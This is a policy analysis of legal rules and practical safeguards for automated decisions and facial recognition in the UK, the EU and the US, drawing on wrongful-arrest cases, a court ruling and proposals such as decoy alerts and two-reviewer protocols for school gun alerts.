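The UK relaxed its general rules on automated decisions while it was planning stricter rules for facial recognition. British data protection law used to follow Article 22 of the EU's GDPR closely. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

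The old restriction still applies to especially sensitive data, including biometrics used to identify someone. Data protection law would now let an agency fine a driver from a plate reading that nobody had checked, but the agency would need consent or specific legal authority to do the same with a face match. The Act therefore moves human review of plate readings to the appeal stage. Most people don't appeal, so most mistakes go uncorrected.

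Police have their own version of the rules. For example, they can delay telling the person if prompt notice would harm an investigation, but somebody must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

The Act improves on the old law in one way. It defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so merely pressing a button shouldn't count. It doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about this.

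### Local bans and state limits in the United States

The United States has no federal law specifically about police use of facial recognition. In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using it, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. A ban removes the need for human review only if it works, and the Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Tracol notes that New York City's biometric privacy law exempts government agencies, so it doesn't restrict the police.

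States have mostly allowed the searches and limited what police can do with the results. Under Washington State's 2020 law, a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause. The law also requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects and, unlike the British Act, defines the term. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. Because both requirements concern the reviewer, a trained officer who approves a match after looking at it for two seconds would seem to meet them.

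Maryland's stricter 2024 law allows a face match to support probable cause only alongside additional evidence that police have established independently. A second comparison of the same two faces wouldn't count as independent evidence. In New Jersey, a committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

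### Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams

The most detailed American rules came from a lawsuit. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software had matched an old driving-licence photo of him to poor security footage. A security contractor, who had seen the footage but not the theft, then picked him from a photo line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

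In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its rules. Detroit police can no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the matched person to the crime before they can put that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

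The settlement's line-up rule binds only Detroit. If it had applied in Jacksonville, detectives there would have had to find other evidence before showing Jalil Richardson's picture to the witnesses, which might have prevented his arrest.

### The Osorio ruling

A federal judge in Kentucky has applied a similar principle under the Constitution. In 2024 police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. ID Tech, citing Reuters, says he is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

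Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied solely on facial recognition to identify him. According to the complaint, Florence police policy treats a match only as a lead, not as proof of identity. Jacksonville Beach had much the same policy when its police arrested Robert Dillon.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. This is the test for qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke a rule that any reasonable official would have known.

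On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arresting someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that the person has committed a crime. He also found that qualified immunity does not protect Kilmer at this stage of the case.

The judge wrote that there was "good reason" to think nobody would have issued a warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. An American warrant is a form of human review, since a judge has to approve it. But a judge who doesn't know that the identification came from software can't ask how reliable the software is. If courts hold detectives liable for leaving this out, that review should work better.

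The ruling came early in the case, when the defendant asked for dismissal. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Nobody has yet proved that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and he can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. Other federal judges don't have to follow the decision, but lawyers for people like Dillon and Angela Lipps can cite it.

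The Osorio rule also leaves open what counts as corroboration. A detective might say he corroborated a match by comparing the photographs himself, as the one in Fargo did. Richardson's case had two eyewitnesses, and two judges found probable cause. Unless courts require the other evidence to be independent of the match, as Maryland's law and Detroit's settlement do, police could satisfy the rule and still arrest the same innocent people.

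### Would a glance at a screen satisfy the rule?

Suppose an officer looks at an alert for two seconds, sees two similar faces and presses "accept". A colleague stops the person and then arrests them because of the match.

In the EU, a glance at a match probably isn't enough review for an arrest if the officer accepts every match, because data protection authorities don't count a token gesture as human involvement. Whether a glance is enough is much less clear if the officer has been trained and sometimes rejects a match. From December 2027, the two-person rule would require a second officer to check the match, but that officer could also take only two seconds, and the country might have exempted its police from the rule.

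In Britain, a two-second glance at a face match would be enough for an officer to stop someone, as long as the officer only asks questions. It might also be enough for an arrest, if the courts treat a face match like the computer entry in *Hough*. The 2025 Act's requirement of meaningful involvement suggests that a glance is not enough, but no regulation yet defines whether a review that short is meaningful.

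American law is the strictest about arrests, at least in Maryland and Detroit, where the officer would need independent evidence however carefully he had compared the faces. The Osorio ruling would also help, unless a court accepted the officer's own glance as corroboration, but it doesn't cover stops. Police in the United States can briefly detain someone on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, so a match too weak for an arrest could still lead to a frightening few minutes in handcuffs.

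None of these laws sets a minimum time for comparing the faces or requires a police force to measure how many false alerts its officers catch. If a court wanted to know whether an officer had really compared the faces, it would usually have only the officer's word and a log entry showing that he pressed the button.

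## Which safeguards would reduce the harm?

To check whether its officers really compare the faces, a police force could mix some false alerts in with the real ones and count how many the officers reject. This would need no new law and only a few hours of staff time a year. Most other safeguards have bigger drawbacks, because they let some wanted people go or delay a response that turns out to be necessary.

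### Fewer names and a higher threshold

Shortening a watchlist reduces false alerts in proportion. With lists a tenth as long, London's police would have had about two false alerts by mid-October 2026 instead of 17. But if the force removed names at random, correct alerts would also fall by nine-tenths, and each remaining alert would be no more reliable than before. The force would do better to remove people with no known link to the area, because it would lose few correct alerts.

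Removing people from a watchlist when police have no particular reason to stop them would also prevent unnecessary stops. A stricter list would have spared most of the 86 registered sex offenders whom police stopped at the Notting Hill Carnival, though the police could reply that they had to check all of them to find the seven they arrested.

Watchlist entries go out of date. If each one expires unless somebody renews it, mistaken entries are deleted automatically, but so is the entry for a car that is still missing if a clerk forgets. Software could also suspend any entry that produces matches in two distant cities within an hour. That rule would probably have stopped Rite Aid's 900 alerts for one face on the first day.

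A higher threshold is the safeguard with the best evidence. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the British national tool, raising the threshold removed all the wrong results but made the software miss more people, and it missed Black volunteers most often. Those misses matter most if the police are looking for a missing child.

The match threshold can vary between people on a watchlist. A false alert about a missing child usually leads to an officer asking a child's name, while a missed match could lead to the child's death, so a low threshold makes sense. For someone the police intend to arrest, a false alert does more harm, so the threshold should be higher.

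Better software makes the choice easier. The Home Office says forces can start using its new algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027, more than a year after it published evidence of bias in the old one. Until then, raising the threshold is the obvious remedy.

### Deleting faces and keeping them on the camera

Deletion stops anyone from later finding out where a person was, though it doesn't prevent false alerts. According to the High Court, when London's system finds no match, it immediately deletes the biometric data and blurs the person's image. However, *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) points out that the force also keeps CCTV footage from its deployments for 31 days, and that the system then deletes the footage unviewed. Unless that footage is also blurred, software could recompute the biometric templates from it at any time during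 those 31 days. Immigration Enforcement keeps no footage from its live deployments, which is safer.

If a police force deletes all its footage, people it wrongly stops may lose their best evidence. The force could keep the few minutes around each stop and delete the rest the same day.

Another proposal is to compare faces inside the camera, so that only alerts leave it. A camera could easily store the watchlist, since 17,000 templates of 512 four-byte numbers take up about 35 megabytes. But every camera would then hold a copy, which a thief could steal and which could go out of date. The system would also still mistake the same people for one another. And the camera's owner could later change the software to send every face to a central computer, so this protects the public only if an outsider can inspect the software.

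### Testing the reviewers

Hiding the software's result from reviewers should reduce the harm a little, judging by Howard and colleagues' laboratory experiment with labelled faces, though the effect may differ in police work.

Hiding the software's verdict is also harder than it sounds. If every pair on the screen comes from an alert, the reviewer knows that the software matched the faces, even if she can't see the score. A force could solve this by adding decoys, pairs of similar-looking volunteers whom it knows to be different people. If one pair in five is a decoy, the reviewer can no longer assume that nearly every pair is a match. She also sees mismatches more often, which should make her less likely to miss one.

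Decoys would also let the force measure how good its reviewers are. With one decoy for every four alerts, London would have needed about 720 by mid-October 2026, which would take six hours to review at 30 seconds each. If reviewers rejected 80% of the decoys, the force would know their true catch rate on such pairs to within about three percentage points. With only the 17 real false alerts, the margin would be about 19 points.

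Airports already test baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The main risk of using such decoys in live facial recognition is that an operator studies one while a wanted person walks away, so the system should show them only at quiet moments. It should also reveal each decoy as soon as the reviewer answers, before anyone radios officers on the street.

In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, the biometrics commissioner, Webster (2026), asks for a law that keeps human judgement "authoritative" and guards against police merely following an algorithm's output. This is a good aim, but a force needs some test of this kind to show that it has achieved it.

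Reviewers need time as well as independence, since two seconds is too short even for forensic examiners. In a retrospective search, an extra half minute makes almost no difference. The software could disable the "accept" button for that long and leave "reject" available, although this wouldn't ensure that reviewers used the time to look.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the face

For arrests, the most useful safeguard is to first check evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as Jalil Richardson's timesheets or Angela Lipps's bank records. This might take a detective a few hours.

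Detroit requires other evidence before a photo line-up. This rule would have made police look further in the many known cases where a witness picked the wrong person. It will also let some guilty people go free when a match and a witness are all the police have, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

The evidence that Detroit's rule has worked is encouraging but weak. The city's three known wrongful arrests date from 2019, 2020 and 2023, and no later case has come to light since the settlement of June 2024. Three arrests in five years is a rate of 0.6 a year, so if the rule had done nothing, about 1.5 more would have been expected by late 2026. The chance of no further arrests would still be e^−1.5, or about 22%, and the chance of none being publicly known would be higher, because these cases typically take about a year to become public.

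### A gun alert that stays cancelled

Baltimore County Public Schools says it already had a rule that no further police or safety action follows a cancelled gun alert. The reviewers at Kenwood High School followed it, but the principal reported the alert by phone. A better design has to cover phone calls as well as software. It also has to cover automatic responses, because Omnilert's system can notify police or lock doors when it detects a gun (Conduit Street, *Safer Schools*, 2023).

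These rules would do it:

1. The system gives each alert a number and sends it to two reviewers on duty, and to nobody else.
2. Either reviewer can confirm the alert, but both must agree to cancel it. If they have done neither after two minutes, it goes to the police labelled "not yet reviewed".
3. Once a reviewer confirms an alert, the police, the principal and the school's officer all see it in one app, which shows its current status whenever they open it. Nobody sends it by text message.
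4. The police dispatch computer checks the status before it sends a car. If the reviewers cancel the alert after that, the computer recalls the car.
5. If somebody phones the police about a cancelled alert, the dispatcher says that it was cancelled and asks whether the caller has personally seen or heard anything. If not, no car goes. If so, the dispatcher opens a new report in the caller's own words.
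6. If another camera detects a gun, that is a new alert. It goes to a different reviewer, who doesn't see the earlier decision.
7. Officers see the picture and the alert's status before they approach anyone.

Under these rules, the Kenwood principal would not have been told about the alert that evening. Police would not go to the school because of a cancelled alert, but a teacher who saw a gun could still call them.

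If the cancellation was a mistake, an armed person is at the school and no help is on the way. Under these rules, help comes only after another camera detects the gun or somebody sees it, which might not happen before the first shot. Under the old arrangement, the principal might have caught the reviewers' error. But at Kenwood, police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, and a school shooting can be over by then, so the district loses little by removing this backup.

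Requiring two people to cancel an alert is a harder choice, because it reduces the number of real threats missed but increases the number of false alerts confirmed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a district has 1,000 alerts a year, five of which show a real threat. A reviewer wrongly cancels 2% of the real threats and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alerts. The second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes about real threats, but their mistakes about false alerts are independent.

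| | One reviewer decides | Two must agree to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats cancelled | One every 10 years | One every 20 years |
| Police sent to false alerts | 10 times a year | 20 times a year |

Over 20 years, the second reviewer catches one more real threat and causes 200 more police responses to crisp packets and umbrellas. Whether this is worth it depends on what the police do when they arrive. Many parents would accept 200 such visits if one officer first looked from a distance, but if eight cars arrive and officers draw their guns, the visits could get a child killed.

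Staff should be able to undo the first response to an uncertain alert. They could turn other cameras towards the person who triggered it, or lock the outer doors in a way that still lets people leave. But if that person were a gunman outside, locking the doors would leave anyone else outside, such as a football team, shut out with him.

Keeping two reviewers on duty around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees. A district could save money by paying a company that reviews alerts for many schools, as Baltimore County chose to do in 2023, according to Conduit Street. However, the company's reviewers wouldn't know the school, and they would still have to follow the same rules about whom to tell.

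Other systems could start with a step that is easy to reverse. If a customer's fingerprint check fails, a ration shop could hand over the grain and investigate later. If the customer was a fraud, the loss is one month's grain. But dishonest dealers would exploit this, so somebody would have to check the dealers who report unusually many failures.

Somebody on duty also needs the power to stop a whole stream of alerts, and a reason to use it. If New York's bus cameras had paused ticketing on any block where several drivers in a row won their appeals, far fewer people might have been fined because of the mistake in the M79's map. The UK's planned watchdog could seek a court injunction against a police force, but that process is far too slow for dealing with a map error.

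### Telling people, and counting the mistakes

People can't challenge a face match they don't know about. Police could add a line to the arrest papers saying that software had suggested the suspect. This would take almost no effort and would let a defence lawyer ask what other candidates the software returned. Police may have good reasons to delay disclosure in a few investigations, but rarely after they have charged somebody.

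People also need to know where to complain. Gikay wants a single body to handle complaints about police use, and Webster wants a single point of contact for oversight. But the data regulator, the ICO, would keep its own powers over police data, and it warns in *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* that two regulators could reach contradictory decisions. One regulator could then uphold a wrongly stopped person's complaint while the other rejected a complaint about the same stop.

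When a complaint gets a wrong record corrected, the copies stay wrong. Each copy should show where it came from and when it expires, so that the original agency can send a correction to everyone who holds it. If copies had expired weekly, the nurse with the mistyped plate would have avoided most of her stops. But genuine entries will also expire if the connection between agencies fails.

Logs help outsiders find misuse. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 still requires police to keep logs, but it removed the duty to record a justification for each look-up. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* overstates this change when it says the Act removed the duty to maintain logs. Officers who misuse the system won't record their real reason, but an auditor can check a false reason against the case it mentions, which is impossible if no reason is recorded.

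The ICO is auditing police forces that use facial recognition and plans to publish what it finds. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to require that results be published for each demographic group and that researchers be given access. London's police could start by publishing the ethnicity of the 17 people their cameras wrongly flagged in 2026. They would have to protect these people's privacy because there are so few of them, but they gave the same information about the previous ten people wrongly flagged.

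### Should police use live facial recognition at all?

Most of these safeguards are meant to stop a system from picking the wrong person, so they don't address objections that apply even when it works correctly. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* starts from the principle that people shouldn't have to identify themselves to police unless officers suspect them of something, but live facial recognition checks everybody who walks past. On this view, a more accurate camera is worse because it brings the state closer to knowing where everyone is.

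Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, thinks a ban would deprive police of a valuable tool. He cites more than 900 arrests in London in one year, and says a ban would also have prevented police from learning how to use the technology safely. He adds that campaigners once opposed ordinary CCTV, which is now widely accepted.

Big Brother Watch's comparison of a face scan to an identity check is too strong for London's cameras as they work now. An officer who asks a passer-by for her papers learns her name, but the police don't learn it from a scan if she isn't on the watchlist and the system deletes her template. This difference depends entirely on who is on the watchlist. If the police added every passport photograph, the same cameras would identify almost everybody, and people in the street wouldn't notice the change.

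The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the limits will last. Big Brother Watch has some evidence that they won't, since police forces tend to keep measures they introduce as trials. The fixed cameras in Croydon began as a pilot, and the Metropolitan Police now plan more in the West End. But the 2020 ruling against South Wales Police led to clearer rules about who can go on a watchlist.

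Gikay's arrest figure doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how many of those people the same officers would have caught without cameras. He is right that a ban makes this impossible to study, but British police have run live trials since 2016 without making a convincing comparison. The government is now spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, although JUSTICE had asked it to pause the new vans until the consultation was finished. If the government drew lots to decide which forces get the vans first, it could compare how many wanted people each force arrests, at almost no extra cost.

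### How narrow should the exceptions be?

Few of the groups that want a ban expect to get a complete one. Statewatch comes closest, saying that no legal framework could be adequate and warning against copying the EU's AI Act, whose safeguards it considers vague and easy to get around. If the government allows live use anyway, Statewatch wants an independent body to approve or refuse each request. Big Brother Watch would accept the EU's rules as a minimum. In its consultation response, Liberty (2026) also favours a ban modelled on the EU's, with exceptions for serious needs.

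JUSTICE and Webster would forbid all uses that the law doesn't specifically permit, and require independent approval in advance for the riskiest uses. Webster's model is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which makes certain kinds of surveillance a crime unless an agency follows its rules. The ICO is more favourable to the police and supports responsible use, with more specific rules and independent testing.

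Gikay believes a superintendent's approval is enough for ordinary deployments, and says there is no evidence that this system works badly. However, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner reported in November 2026 that Webster had since watched live deployments and seen differences in practice between forces. This is a reason for common standards, though it doesn't prove that superintendents approve the wrong deployments. Independent approval also needn't add much work. London ran 295 deployments in about 41 weeks, so a judge would have had to consider about one a day.

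The two sides disagree less about minor crime than it seems. Gikay would not let police deploy the cameras solely for offences that carry a fine or a short prison sentence. He cites a government survey of 3,920 people, in which 88% to 89% accepted live facial recognition for terrorism and murder but only 56% did for antisocial behaviour. But he would allow minor offenders on a watchlist if the operation was mainly about serious crime. A London list of 17,000 names will always include many serious offenders, so his rule might change almost nothing there.

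JUSTICE's version would restrict police much more, because it would require reasonable suspicion tied to the particular place and watchlist. Officers would need grounds to expect people on that list to be there. They would probably lose many of the arrests that come from scanning a busy street for anyone on a long list.

Liberty also wants a central register and, except in an emergency, 14 days' public notice of each deployment. It says police usually announce a deployment on social media that morning, when few people will see it. Longer notice would let people, including wanted people, avoid the cameras. Police could measure the effect on arrests by announcing some deployments two weeks ahead and others on the day.

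There is little evidence about the effects of bans, and no published study appears to compare crime or wrongful arrests before and after an American city adopted one. The known results are mostly evasions, such as officers in San Francisco and Austin asking other forces to run searches for them. A ban should therefore also cover results from outsiders. Police may still have run far fewer searches than they would have without a ban, so the evasions don't show that bans fail.

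### One rule for police and shops?

A strict law for police could push the same surveillance to private operators. Webster warns of a "perverse two-tier system" in which shops use unreliable systems and then expect police to act on the results. Very few cameras in public places belong to the police. In September 2025, Hammersmith and Fulham Council in London announced a £3.2 million plan for live facial recognition cameras and AI upgrades to 500 existing cameras. The council wrote, in a paper quoted by Liberty, that the scheme "cannot and does not operate without a police support team."

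Big Brother Watch and Statewatch want their restrictions to apply to businesses too. JUSTICE would cover private companies that use the technology for law enforcement in places such as shops and leisure centres. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page also argues for consistent standards. Gikay disagrees because police have powers of arrest and work under a separate part of data protection law, so a shared rule might suit neither the police nor the shops. The ICO wants more analysis and debate before anyone extends the police rules to other organisations.

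The government has chosen to include other public bodies, such as councils, in its framework and to write a separate code for businesses. Liberty's proposal doesn't currently ask for the framework to cover shops, but it would fill the plan's most dangerous gap by requiring the police to treat a private match as their own once it leads to police action. A Facewatch alert about a serious offender would then need the same testing, review and records as an alert from a police van.

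Liberty's rule wouldn't have helped Danielle Horan, the shopper wrongly accused of theft. She needed to see the accusation and have somebody check it against the till receipt. The code for businesses could require both before a shop shares a customer's face with other shops. This would delay some warnings about real thieves, but a shop can check a receipt in a few minutes.
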